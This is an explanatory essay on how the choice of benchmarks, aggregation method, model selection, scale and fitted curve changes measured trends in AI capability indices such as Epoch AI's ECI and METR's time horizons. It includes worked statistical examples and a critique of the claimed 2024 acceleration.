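# How the choice of benchmarks changes measured trends in AI progress

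## What a combined AI progress trend is, and the choices behind it

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI models. A combined AI progress trend is a line through results from several benchmarks. The horizontal axis shows each model's release date, and the vertical axis shows a summary of its performance. Analysts read the slope of the line as the pace of progress. Two such lines appear in most discussions of that pace. Epoch AI, a research group that collects benchmark results, publishes one for its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do, publishes the other for what it calls the time horizon.

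The slope of a combined AI progress trend depends on which tests an analyst counts, how they merge them, which models they plot and what kind of curve they fit. Changing any of these choices can turn a steady line into an accelerating or flattening one, even when the test results stay the same. Most of this effect is arithmetic, and it begins with the benchmark score itself.

### What a single benchmark can show

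A benchmark score is usually an average. MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects, has about 16,000 questions, and a model's score is the share it gets right. Scores can run from 0% to 100%, but the usable range is often narrower. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) points out that random guessing earns about 25% on questions with four options, and that errors in the benchmark can keep even a perfect model below 100%. The score also depends on the prompt, the software around the model and how much computing the testers allow it.

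A benchmark separates only models whose ability is near its difficulty. Ho and colleagues note that the first GPT model and GPT-2 would both score 0% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, although GPT-2 was much more capable. OpenAI's later models o1 and o3 would probably both ace WinoGrande, an old test of common-sense reasoning. Researchers call a benchmark saturated when the best models score so near the maximum that it no longer separates them. According to Epoch AI, benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years.

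Three mathematics tests in Epoch AI's data show how harder benchmarks become necessary as models improve. GSM8K, a collection of school word problems, clearly separated the models of early 2023. Meta's LLaMA-7B scored 11%, LLaMA-65B scored 54% and OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 92%, which left little room to measure further improvement. On the OTIS Mock AIME, a practice paper for an American school competition, GPT-4 scored only 1%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 7% there in June 2024, o1 reached 73% in December 2024 and GPT-5 reached 87% in August 2025, so this test was also running out of room. GPT-5 still scored only 25% on FrontierMath. None of the three tests can measure progress across the whole range from LLaMA to GPT-5.

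New benchmarks can replace saturated ones, but they cost more to create as models become more capable. According to the LessWrong post *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, having two specialists attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take over 3,200 hours of work and easily cost more than a million dollars. To extend the existing trend line, researchers must also link the new benchmark's scores to the old one's.

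### Averaging the scores

The simplest way to combine results is to average them. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), the paper that introduced METR's time horizon, includes a chart of each model's average success rate across all the tasks. Even this average required a choice of weights. Some tasks belonged to large families of similar tasks, so the researchers gave each task less weight the larger its family was.

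Average scores are easy to read, but they require every model to be run on every test. People often don't bother to run new models on the easy tests, which lowers those models' averages regardless of their ability. A more serious problem is that the shape of the average over time depends on how many easy, medium and hard tests it includes.

### Estimating ability and difficulty together

The alternative is to treat ability as a hidden quantity and the scores as evidence about it. This idea comes from item response theory, a method from educational testing for comparing students who took different tests. Suppose model A took tests 1 and 2, while model B took tests 2 and 3. A and B can be compared directly on test 2. A's results also give some idea of how hard test 1 is relative to test 2, and B's results do the same for test 3, so a model that took only test 1 can be compared with one that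 took only test 3. With enough overlap, this method can place all the models on one scale, producing a composite index with one number per model.

Ho and colleagues worked out the version that the ECI uses. It rests on one formula:

score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope, which governs how sharply scores rise as models pass that difficulty. σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Statisticians call the assumed curve from capability to expected score the link function. Ho and colleagues chose the logistic function for its simplicity. They expected scores to rise roughly in proportion to capability in the middle of the range and level off at the ends.

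Only the scores on the left of the formula are known. The fitting program starts with every C and D at 0 and every α at 1, computes the scores these values imply, and adjusts the values to make the squared gaps between implied and actual scores as small as it can, with a mild penalty on extreme values. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, less than a fifth of the possible pairs. The fit doesn't use release dates or computing power, so any neat trend in the resulting abilities over time isn't built in.

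The current version, described in Epoch AI's *Methodology*, uses Bayesian statistics, so it gives each model a range of plausible values as well as a best estimate. It includes a model only if at least four of the model's scores are between 10% and 90%, because scores outside that range carry little information.

The fit does not determine the scale's zero point or unit. Adding the same number to every C and D leaves the predictions unchanged, and so does doubling every C and D while halving every α. Epoch AI therefore sets the scale by convention, with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150. The scale has no maximum, and only differences between scores are meaningful. Because all the numbers are estimated together, new results can slightly shift the score of a model that nobody has retested.

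Two of Epoch AI's benchmarks show how the slope, α, affects scores. WeirdML, which consists of unusual machine-learning problems, and ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, have the same estimated difficulty of 145.4, but α is 0.08 for WeirdML and 0.21 for ARC-AGI. For the two anchor models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, the formula gives expected scores of about 23% and 59% on WeirdML, and about 4% and 72% on ARC-AGI. The same 20-point difference in ability therefore raises the expected score by 36 percentage points on WeirdML and 68 on ARC-AGI.

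Joint estimation assumes that a single number can represent a model's ability, but Ho and colleagues found exceptions. Claude models did better than the formula predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and worse on GeoBench, which involves images. Joint estimation also doesn't remove the problem of how to weight benchmarks. Splitting a benchmark into two halves of similar difficulty and entering them separately roughly doubles its influence on the index, even though the questions are the same.

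### A worked example with three benchmarks

In a hypothetical field, ability (C) rises by one unit a year, from 0 to 4. The field has an easy, a middle and a hard benchmark, with difficulties (D) of 0, 2 and 4 and the same slope, α = 1.5. (The units are arbitrary and much larger than ECI points.) For the hard benchmark in year 2, C − D is 1 − 4 = −3. Multiplying by the slope gives −4.5, and σ(−4.5) is 1/(1 + 90), or about 1%. The other entries in the table are calculated the same way.

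| Year | Ability C | Easy (D = 0) | Middle (D = 2) | Hard (D = 4) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 50% | 5% | 0.2% | 18% |
| 2 | 1 | 82% | 18% | 1% | 34% |
| 3 | 2 | 95% | 50% | 5% | 50% |
| 4 | 3 | 99% | 82% | 18% | 66% |
| 5 | 4 | 100% | 95% | 50% | 82% |

Someone who follows only the easy benchmark sees a gain of 32 points in the first year and less than one point in the last, and concludes that AI has stalled. Someone who follows only the hard benchmark sees the same gains in reverse order and concludes that progress is accelerating sharply. The average of the two benchmarks rises by 15 or 16 points every year, which correctly shows that progress in this imaginary field is steady.

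The average is straight because the three difficulties happen to be evenly spaced around the abilities of those five years. Without the hard benchmark, the average is 27, 50, 73, 90 and 98%, a clear slowdown. If the easy one is left out instead, the average is 2, 10, 27, 50 and 73%, a clear speed-up. If all three are kept and the field continues at the same pace for two more years, the average rises to 94% and then 98%, flattening because scores are close to the maximum.

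Joint estimation does better here. Solving the formula for ability gives C = D + ln(s/(1 − s))/α, where s is the score as a fraction. In year 3 the rounded scores of 95, 50 and 5% yield abilities of 1.96, 2 and 2.04. The three benchmarks give nearly the same ability, and they would agree in every other year too if the scores were exact. Real scores are never exact, and saturation makes even joint estimation sensitive to small errors. Suppose a few faulty questions lower the year-5 model's score by 0.85 percentage points. On the easy benchmark its exact score drops from 99.75% to 98.9%, which is the year-4 model's score, so the estimate loses a whole year of progress. On the hard benchmark, where the model scores 50%, the same error removes only about eight days of progress.

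The estimates come out evenly spaced because the fit uses the same link function that produced the scores. If we define a new ability θ = e^C and a new difficulty δ = e^D, the formula becomes score = θ^α/(θ^α + δ^α). This predicts exactly the same scores for every model on every benchmark, so no benchmark result could distinguish it from the original. But on the new scale, the field's ability runs 1, 2.7, 7.4, 20, 55 and appears to grow exponentially.

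Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, raises this objection against benchmarks in general. A higher score is decent evidence that one model is better than another, but it does not measure how much better. Lewis compares the ECI to IQ, where modelling assumptions fix the size of the steps. Epoch AI is more confident and holds that a 10-point gain should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on the scale, though it adds that other things people care about need not be linear in ECI points. Lewis seems right about the mathematics. One can still use the index to check whether the trend line got steeper on a given scale, but the result applies only to that scale.

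### Time horizons and the logarithmic axis

METR's answer to the problem of abstract units is to measure difficulty in human working time. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that the model completes half the time. Kwa and colleagues assembled 170 tasks, mostly from software work, which ranged from a second to 30 hours. They collected more than 800 timed attempts by people with relevant skills, and estimated the length of 21 tasks themselves. Then they ran each model about eight times on each task and fitted this curve:

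probability of success = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here t is the time people needed for the task, h is the model's horizon, and β sets how quickly the probability of success falls as tasks get longer. At t = h, that probability is 50%. The formula has the same form as the ECI's, with log h in place of C and log t in place of D, but it measures difficulty by how long people took, whereas the ECI infers difficulty from models' scores.

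A two-hour time horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the model works on its own. The model is usually much faster than a person on tasks it can do. Its chance of success also varies among two-hour tasks, rather than being even on each one. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5, with a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. These horizons apply to software work. METR (2026) estimates that horizons for visual computer use are 40 to 100 times shorter.

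METR plots horizons on a logarithmic axis, where equal distances represent equal multiples, so the step from one minute to two takes as much room as the step from one hour to two. One reason is that the horizons range from 2 seconds for GPT-2 to 110 minutes for o3, a factor of 3,300. On an ordinary axis a metre tall, with o3 at the top, GPT-2 would sit a third of a millimetre above the bottom. The other reason is that a quantity that doubles at regular intervals forms a straight line on a logarithmic axis, and the line's slope converts directly into a doubling time. Kwa and colleagues estimated a doubling time of roughly seven months by fitting a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon against release date.

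The choice between C and e^C is in practice a choice between plotting time horizons in log hours and in hours. The same horizons rise steadily in log hours but accelerate in hours. Human time doesn't settle which plot is fairer, because equal steps in log time may not be equally hard for an AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recomputed the horizons of 26 AIs on 228 tasks without assuming that equal steps are equally hard. Difficulty for the AIs hardly rose between tasks that take humans about 2 minutes and tasks that take about 30. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are the same distance on a log axis.

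Horizons also suffer from saturation. The tasks behind the first estimates mostly took people 8 hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). Claude Opus 4.5's estimated horizon was 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to over 20 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports an estimate of about 12 hours for its successor, Opus 4.6, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR then marked all estimates above 16 hours on that set of tasks as unreliable. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that the capabilities that matter for AI research are also getting harder to measure. Adding longer tasks can restore the test's range, but then the upper and lower ends of the trend line rest on different sets of tasks.

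### The five choices

Whatever the measure, anyone who fits a trend has to settle five things.

- Benchmarks: which tests go in, and how much each one counts. The set may be a broad mixture like the ECI's or a single subject such as mathematics.
- Period: the first and last release dates in the fit. An analyst may go back as far as the data allow or start at some later year.
- Models: every model with a score, or a selection. The usual selection is record-setting models, those that scored higher at release than every earlier model; together they form the frontier.
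- Scale: the units on the vertical axis, such as percent correct, ECI points, hours or the logarithm of hours. For a composite index this choice includes the link function.
- Curve: the shape one fits to the points. It may be a straight line, a line that changes slope at a date called the breakpoint, or a curve that bends all the way, such as an exponential.

One complete set of choices is a specification, and the number of reasonable specifications grows quickly. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) takes four measures of capability and prepares the data for each in four ways. One keeps only record-setting models, and another keeps the main numbered releases of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The other two convert the records into daily values, and one of these is designed to keep a burst of releases from looking like faster progress. Epoch AI fits eight curves to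 each combination, from a straight line to a hyperbola that goes to infinity at a finite date. That makes 128 fits, and varying the starting year would add more.

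## Removing benchmarks from the Epoch Capabilities Index

The choice of benchmarks is the easiest of the five to test. An analyst removes some benchmarks, re-estimates every model's ability from the remaining scores, and fits a new trend line. If the slope hardly changes, it does not depend on any small group of benchmarks. Ho and colleagues ran this kind of test on their 38 benchmarks in November 2025.

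Ho and colleagues' main estimate is that the frontier rose by 0.55 units a year (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67). They got this from a straight line through the record-setting models of 2023 and later. They fixed their scale by giving one benchmark, WinoGrande, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On that scale GPT-4.5 has an ability of 2.09 and GPT-5 has 2.65, so a year of progress is about equal to the gap between those two models, or about 13 points on the ECI scale.

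### A hundred random selections

To test how much this result depends on the choice of benchmarks, Ho and colleagues dropped a random part of the 38, refitted everything and measured the slope again. They did this 100 times. The median slope was 0.54, and the middle 95% of the slopes ran from 0.43 to 0.64, or 78% to 116% of the main estimate. This suggests that the trend isn't the result of two or three benchmarks that happened to show it.

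The paper calls this range a 95% confidence interval, but it is probably too narrow to be one. The range shows how much removing some of the 38 benchmarks changes the slope. A confidence interval should show how much the slope would have changed if someone had collected a different set of 38, which is usually more. There is a standard way to calculate how much more, and it is easiest to follow when only one benchmark is removed at a time.

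### Leaving out one benchmark at a time

In a leave-one-out check on the ECI, an analyst would remove one benchmark and drop any model that then had too few scores. The analyst would re-estimate all the abilities, difficulties and slopes, identify the record-setting models again (they may have changed), fit the line and record its slope. The analyst would then restore that benchmark and repeat the process with the next, until each of the 38 had been removed once.

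The list of 38 slopes has two uses. A benchmark whose removal moves the slope much more than the others do deserves a closer look. The list also gives a standard error for the slope, through a formula that statisticians call the jackknife:

SE = √( (n − 1)/n × Σ(sᵢ − s̄)² )

Here n is the number of benchmarks, sᵢ is the slope without benchmark i, and s̄ is the average of those n slopes.

To illustrate the formula, suppose an index has five benchmarks, each with its own rate of progress, and the slope of the index is the average of those rates, 0.55.

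| Benchmark removed | Its own slope | Average of the other four |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 0.5875 |
| B | 0.50 | 0.5625 |
| C | 0.55 | 0.5500 |
| D | 0.60 | 0.5375 |
| E | 0.70 | 0.5125 |

The squared distances of the last column from 0.55 add up to 0.003125. Multiplying by 4/5 gives 0.0025, and the square root of that is 0.05. The textbook formula for the standard error of an average of five numbers also gives 0.05, so the jackknife is correct here. The numbers in the last column have a standard deviation of only 0.025, because any two of them share three of their four benchmarks. Using that standard deviation as the uncertainty would understate it by a factor of two. With 38 benchmarks, the factor would be √37, or about six.

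Ho and colleagues report no leave-one-out check, although a single fit takes them only seconds. Such a check would show directly which benchmark is behind a result, which random subsampling does not. Some benchmarks probably influence the results more than others, because some have more than 40 scores in their data, while the newest tend to have few high scores. The paper warns that the fit probably overestimates the difficulty of these newest benchmarks.

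### From subsamples to a standard error

Random subsampling needs the same kind of correction. Let S² be the variance of the slopes among individual benchmarks, and let each subsample keep a share f of the n benchmarks. For a simple average, two results from sampling theory apply:

- The subsample slopes vary around the full-set slope with variance (1 − f) × S²/(fn).
- The full-set slope itself has a sampling variance of S²/n.

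Dividing the second variance by the first gives f/(1 − f), so

standard error = √(f/(1 − f)) × standard deviation of the subsample slopes

If each subsample keeps 80% of the benchmarks, the multiplier is √(0.8/0.2) = 2. This matches the invented example, which also kept 80% by removing one benchmark in five. The raw spread equals the standard error only when each subsample drops half the benchmarks.

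Ho and colleagues write that they dropped "some fraction" of the benchmarks but don't give a number, so their range of 0.43 to 0.64 could correspond to quite different margins of error.

| Share of benchmarks dropped | Multiplier | Corrected 95% margin around the slope |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.0 | ± 0.11 |
| 30% | 1.5 | ± 0.16 |
| 20% | 2.0 | ± 0.21 |
| 10% | 3.0 | ± 0.32 |

If a fifth of the benchmarks were dropped, the interval around 0.55 would run from 0.34 to 0.76. The frontier is clearly rising in every row of the table, but its pace could be uncertain by a factor of two or more.

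These margins are rough because the ECI is a joint fit, not a simple average. Removing benchmarks leaves models with fewer scores and weakens the links between old tests and new ones. This adds noise that a different, complete set of 38 benchmarks would not have, so the corrected margins may be somewhat too wide. The original interval of 0.45 to 0.67 cannot replace them, because it appears to reflect how the record-setting models scatter around the line when all the benchmarks are included. Its similarity to the subsampling range looks like a coincidence.

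### Overlap, anchors and earlier models

Ho and colleagues also varied the minimum number of benchmarks a model needed to be included. Their main analysis excludes models with scores on three or fewer. Relaxing this rule left the estimated abilities much the same but produced more outliers, models whose estimates were implausibly high or low. This is expected, because a single odd result has more influence on the estimate for a model with few scores.

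In another check, replacing WinoGrande as the anchor, the benchmark that fixes the scale, again changed the estimates little. This test was easy to pass because, apart from the effect of the mild penalty on extreme values, a new anchor only relabels the scale, like switching from Celsius to Fahrenheit.

Adding earlier data changed the trend more than most removals of benchmarks did. When Ho and colleagues added about 100 scores from before 2023, the slope fell to 0.42 units a year, with an interval from 0.37 to 0.46. That is lower than nearly all of the hundred slopes from random selections of benchmarks. The early data are thin, and the researchers trust them less than the later data.

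### Benchmarks on which labs publish scores

Removing benchmarks at random cannot reveal a fault that most of them share. If AI developers train their models to do well on popular tests, or publish only the flattering results, any random selection will include some of the affected benchmarks. Ho and colleagues therefore separated the benchmarks on which at least one of eight large developers had published a score from the rest.

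The researchers used only benchmarks from 2024 or later, because the unreported ones tend to be newer and harder. This left nine reported benchmarks, which they compared with the ten unreported ones that covered the most models. They estimated every model's ability separately from each group. Putting the two estimates on one scale requires a benchmark that belongs to both groups, so they used each benchmark in that role in turn and averaged the results. Models' estimated ability was 0.12 units higher on the reported benchmarks, equivalent to about two and a half months of progress at the average pace.

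To test how easily a gap of this size could arise by chance, Ho and colleagues randomly split the benchmarks into two groups, 100 times for each anchor, and recorded the gap each time. The p-value, which is the share of random splits with a gap at least as large as the real one, ranged from 0.10 to 0.37 depending on the anchor and averaged 0.22. They concluded that they had no statistically significant evidence of developers optimising for benchmarks or reporting scores selectively.

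With so few benchmarks, the test can rule out only a large effect. Assuming the gaps from random splits follow a bell curve around zero, a p-value of 0.22 for a gap of 0.12 implies a standard error of about 0.10 if the test counted gaps in both directions, or about 0.16 if it counted only those in favour of the reported group. The 95% interval for the true gap would then extend up to 0.31 or 0.42, which excludes an advantage worth a full year of progress but not one worth half a year.

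The effect of such an advantage on the trend depends on whether it grew over time. A constant advantage would raise the whole line without changing its slope. An advantage that grew from zero to 0.3 units over two years would add 0.15 units a year to the apparent rise in ability on the reported benchmarks, more than a quarter of the measured slope. The comparison measures only the average gap, so it cannot distinguish between these cases.

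The division into groups is also crude. A single published score puts a benchmark in the reported group, whether or not anyone trained for it, and a developer may train for a test it never mentions. Epoch AI acknowledges that developers may cherry-pick the scores they report. To limit this, it runs some tests itself and collects results from independent leaderboards, but that helps less with the older tests. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists 59 benchmarks in the current index, and the scores for 14 of them come from developers' own reports. Those 14 include MMLU, GSM8K and WinoGrande, which help to place the early models on the scale.

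### Missing benchmarks and related benchmarks

Removing benchmarks from the index can't show how benchmarks outside its pool would have changed the trend. Ho and colleagues think their pool probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning. Epoch AI looks for benchmarks that are diverse, economically valuable, unsaturated and widely used, but the formula requires scores between 0 and 1. This excludes tests such as WebDev Arena, which give models chess-style ratings.

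Cybersecurity is a clear example of such a gap. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI*, which describes versions of the index for single subjects, reports that the general pool has almost no cybersecurity benchmarks and that Epoch AI had to add 34 to build a cyber version. The mathematics and software versions cannot be used to test how removing benchmarks changes the trend. They keep the benchmark difficulties and slopes from the general fit and re-estimate only the models' abilities, which scales every subject to the same overall pace.

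Later additions to the data provide a partial check. The 2025 paper lists abilities for 17 well-known models, which can be converted to ECI points and compared with the values Epoch AI was using on 1 September 2026, when the fit included many newer models. Two of the 17 are the anchors, whose values are fixed. The other 15 moved by less than one point on average. GPT-4 went from 125.0 to 126.2 and GPT-4.5 from 136.7 to 137.6. Claude Opus 4 moved most, from 140.7 to 143.0, or about two months of progress. The estimates for these older models have therefore been stable, although the two fits presumably share many of the same old scores.

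The tests so far also treat each benchmark as separate evidence, although some are closely related. Epoch AI's current list contains ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, OSWorld and OSWorld 2.0, and four entries for FrontierMath, which cover two levels of difficulty in an old and a new version. (If a model has scores on both versions, only the new one is kept.) The list also includes METR's time horizons. The field's two best-known trend lines, Epoch's index and METR's time horizons, are therefore no longer fully independent, and agreement between them is weaker evidence than it looks.

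The five-benchmark example shows how splitting a benchmark, which doubles its weight, affects a robustness test. If benchmark E, with its slope of 0.70, enters as two halves, the average rises from 0.55 to 0.575, although no questions were added. If all five enter as halves, the average stays at 0.55 but the jackknife standard error falls from 0.05 to 0.033, so the index appears more precise without any new data. Subsampling has the same weakness, because a random selection that drops one half will usually keep the other.

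The remedy is to remove whole families of benchmarks instead of single ones, such as all of FrontierMath or both versions of OSWorld, and to set n in the jackknife formula to the number of families. Deciding what counts as a family takes judgment, since two coding benchmarks by different teams may have as much in common as two versions of one test.

### A stable average can hide a change of pace

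The slopes from the hundred random selections are averages over the whole period, so they don't show whether a speed-up or slowdown within it would survive the removal of benchmarks. For example, one selection could give a steady 0.55 units a year for two years, and another 0.35 in the first year and 0.75 in the second. If models are evenly spaced in time, a single straight line fitted to either selection has a slope of 0.55. But the slope ratio, the rate after the breakpoint divided by the rate before it, is 1 for the first selection and 2.1 for the second.

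A claim about acceleration therefore needs a separate test, in which the analyst refits the breakpoint for each selection of benchmarks and reports the spread in the ratio of the later rate of progress to the earlier one. Ho and colleagues fit a breakpoint in April 2024, after which progress is 1.95 times as fast, but they don't report results for it across the random selections. The ratio is likely to be less stable than the average rate, because each part of the line is fitted to fewer record-setting models and an error in either part changes the ratio.

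### The Bayesian version

In November 2026 Epoch AI switched the ECI to a Bayesian model. In the report introducing it, Emilia Álvarez and Alexander Barry say the model gives better-justified estimates of uncertainty. The earlier least-squares method gave a single best fit, so Epoch AI estimated the margin of error by refitting the index to randomly resampled data. Its September 2026 trend analysis, for example, used 500 such refits.

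The Bayesian model produces many complete solutions, called draws. Each draw contains an ability for every AI model and a difficulty and slope for every benchmark. Solutions that explain the scores better appear more often. Epoch AI publishes each AI model's average ability across the draws, with a 90% credible interval from the 5th to the 95th percentile.

The new version also estimates how noisy each benchmark is. Under least squares, a score five percentage points from its expected value counted the same on every benchmark. Now Epoch AI gives each benchmark a noise level σ_b and assumes that scores scatter around the expected score μ with

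standard deviation = 2σ_b√(μ(1 − μ))

For a benchmark with σ_b = 0.1, this is 10 percentage points at an expected score of 50%, 6 points at 90% and 2 points at 99%. A surprising result now changes a model's estimated ability less on an erratic benchmark than an equally surprising result does on a consistent one.

The draws also help in comparing two models. In the September data, GPT-5.5 had an interval from 156.4 to 161.5 and GPT-5.5 Pro had one from 159.0 to 164.9. The intervals overlap, but the two models share part of the uncertainty. If the hard benchmarks are harder than estimated, both models are more capable than estimated. An analyst can account for this by counting the draws in which GPT-5.5 Pro scores higher. An analyst can also fit a trend line to each draw and report the range of slopes.

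Epoch AI fixes the two anchor models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, at 130 and 150 in every draw, so they have no interval. The intervals of all other models describe their position relative to those two. In the September data, which used the same anchors, the interval was 2.3 points wide for GPT-5.1, which scores almost the same as GPT-5, but 6.4 points for Claude Fable 5 and 17.8 points for LLaMA-7B, which are further from the anchors.

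The ECI scale fixes the scores of Claude 3.5 Sonnet (released 20 June 2024) and GPT-5 (released 7 August 2025) 20 points apart, whichever benchmarks are included. If the removal test is repeated in ECI points, removing benchmarks can change the rest of the trend only relative to that fixed 20-point rise. A slope measured in ECI points may therefore look more stable than the evidence justifies.

The credible intervals also don't account for the choice of benchmarks, because every draw uses the same 59. The statistical model assumes that errors on different benchmarks are independent, given ability, difficulty and slope. If AI models do unexpectedly well on ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 for the same reason, the results are still treated as two independent pieces of evidence, which makes the intervals too narrow. Measuring the trend without FrontierMath still requires removing it and refitting the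 index.

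## Whether AI progress sped up in 2024

The claim that AI progress nearly doubled in speed in April 2024 began as a secondary result in a November 2025 paper by Ho and colleagues. They fitted a line with one change of slope to the record-setting models of 2023 and later. The frontier rose by 0.352 units a year before April 2024 and by 0.689 units a year afterwards, a ratio of 1.95. They counted an acceleration as detected only if the ratio exceeded 2, so this one narrowly missed the threshold.

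Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* repeated the analysis with scores up to December 2025 and some models from before 2023. It reports progress of 8.3 ECI points a year before 8 April 2024 and 15.5 points a year after. These rates are close to Ho and colleagues' slopes, which are about 8.4 and 16.4 when converted to the same scale. The ratio of the two new rates was 1.85, which Epoch AI rounded up to "a 90% acceleration" in its headline summary. Epoch AI also found a 40% acceleration in METR's time horizons, starting in October 2024.

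Epoch AI summarized the result in its newsletter by saying that the pace of progress had "nearly doubled", and warned that scores from before 2023 are very uncertain. The website Tech Jack Solutions then wrote that progress had "snapped upward at a specific point".

The change in trend looks abrupt because of the choice of curve. Epoch AI compared a straight line with a line that bends once, and left smooth exponential growth for later work. Even if progress had sped up gradually over two years, the bent line would have fitted better than the straight one and given an exact date for the change. When it launched the index, Epoch AI cautioned that real accelerations might be more gradual than a single break.

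### Fitting two lines and a date

The bent line has the formula

score = a + b·t + c·max(0, t − τ)

Here t is the release date and τ is the breakpoint. The last term is zero before τ, so the slope is b before τ and b + c after it. For any fixed τ, ordinary least squares gives the best a, b and c directly, so only τ requires a search. Epoch AI tried 5,000 dates and kept the one with the smallest squared error. It skipped the first and last tenth of the period, where one or two models could give a line almost any slope.

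The formula forces the two lines to meet at τ. Epoch AI first fitted the lines one after the other and shifted the second until it touched the first. It corrected the method to fit both together after someone pointed out that this would work better. The correction moved the breakpoint by one day and changed the slopes by about 0.1 points a year.

Allowing a gap between the lines can make a much larger difference. In a later analysis with data from September 2026, Epoch AI fitted one line to reasoning models and another to the rest. On 12 September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, o1-mini and o1-preview, the reasoning line was already 4.7 points higher. Two lines that must meet cannot include such a jump, so the slope changes earlier to compensate. Epoch AI's two separate lines, extended backwards, cross in early February 2024, seven months before that release. A breakpoint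 in April 2024 is therefore compatible with a jump in September, even if nothing in particular happened in April.

The date of the break is also imprecise. Epoch AI redrew its set of models at random, with replacement, and repeated the fit each time. The middle 90% of the breakpoints ran from 17 March 2023 to 19 August 2024. The slope before the break ranged from 6 to 11 points a year, the slope after it from 13 to 18, and the ratio of the later slope to the earlier one from 1.3 to 3.1.

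### The price of searching for the date

Random scatter makes any series bend a little somewhere. If an analyst picks one date in advance and tests for a bend there at the usual 5% level, a steady trend will produce a false alarm one time in twenty. Trying many dates and reporting the best one raises that rate. Five independent tests would produce at least one false alarm 23% of the time (1 − 0.95⁵). Neighbouring dates split the models in nearly the same way, so testing 5,000 dates is equivalent to running only a handful of independent tests, but that is still enough to push the false alarm rate well above 5%.

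The usual test statistic is n × ln(RSS₁/RSS₂), where n is the number of points, RSS₁ is the squared error of the straight line and RSS₂ is that of the line with a bend. The 5% critical value for one change of slope is 3.84 if the date is fixed in advance. In 1993 the econometrician Donald Andrews calculated how much higher the critical value must be when the analyst searches for the date. It is about 8.7 for a change in one coefficient if the search leaves out 15% of the series at each end, and about 9.1 if it leaves out 10%. Jushan Bai and Pierre Perron extended the theory to several breaks in 1998, and their values for a single break are nearly the same.

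Epoch AI did not report this statistic, but one can calculate it from the Akaike and Bayesian information criteria (AIC and BIC). Both measure how badly a curve fits and add a penalty for each parameter, so lower is better. The AIC was 48.8 for the straight line, which has two parameters, and 43.6 for the bent line, which Epoch AI counted as having four. The AIC penalty is 2 per parameter, so the values without penalties are 44.8 and 35.6, a difference of 9.2.

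| Standard | Improvement in fit needed |
|---|---|
| 5% test, date fixed in advance | 3.84 |
| AIC prefers the bent line | 4.0 |
| BIC prefers the bent line | 5.7 |
| 5% test, date found by search | about 9 |
| Epoch AI's bent line | 9.2 |

The break easily passes the ordinary test but only just passes the corrected one. Andrews's critical values are for long series and a coefficient that jumps, whereas Epoch AI fitted lines that meet at the break to 17 record-setting models. The short series raises the threshold and the joined lines lower it. For 17 evenly spaced points with independent errors, these effects nearly cancel, and the threshold is about 8.8. The real points are unevenly spaced, and they aren't independent because each record has to beat the one before. The result is moderate evidence that the pace changed, weaker than the uncorrected test suggests.

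Epoch AI's other robustness check doesn't add much. Across 2,000 resampled versions of the frontier, AIC favoured the bent line over the straight one 90% of the time, and BIC did so about 80% of the time. But both criteria penalise the breakpoint as if it were an ordinary parameter, which makes it easy for a bent line to be favoured. In the idealised case of 17 evenly spaced points, searching over breakpoint dates would lead AIC to favour a bent line for roughly a third of perfectly steady trends, and BIC for about a sixth. Resampling also starts from data that already contain the bend, so it can't show how often a steady trend would produce one.

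### False alarms in simulated data

Ho and colleagues measured their method's false-alarm rate on simulated data, for which they knew the true rate of progress. A typical run had 30 benchmarks that became steadily harder and 600 models spread over ten years. Each model had scores on a random quarter of the benchmarks, and the researchers discarded scores close to 0% or 100%. In some runs, ability rose two, four or eight times as fast after a chosen date. The researchers then estimated abilities from the scores alone, searched for a breakpoint and calculated the slope ratio.

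With moderate noise, the method detected a twofold acceleration within two to three months if all models sped up. Noise affected detection time the most, and raising it from half the baseline level to four times that level made detection take 4.1 times as long on average. Detection was 27% faster when every model accelerated than when only a quarter of them did. Surprisingly, a fourfold acceleration took almost as long to detect as a twofold one.

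The researchers also simulated fields with no acceleration. The method still reported one in 38% of cases on average, with a range of 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the length of the period. At a 38% false-positive rate, even if the method never missed a real acceleration, a reported acceleration would multiply the odds of a real one by only 1/0.38, or about 2.6. Someone who initially gave an acceleration a one-in-five chance should put it at no more than 40% after the method reports one.

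Ho and colleagues likewise recommend the method for flagging possible accelerations for further study. They call it "fairly *ad hoc*" and suggest that established time-series techniques could reduce false alarms. The method did not flag the 2024 result, 1.95, even as a possible acceleration.

### Where the series begins

The claim that progress accelerated depends more on the period chosen than on the test. Adding the slower years before 2023 lowered Ho and colleagues' estimate of the average pace from 0.55 to 0.42 units a year. It also reduced the estimated acceleration to a factor of about 1.7 and moved its date to the middle of 2024.

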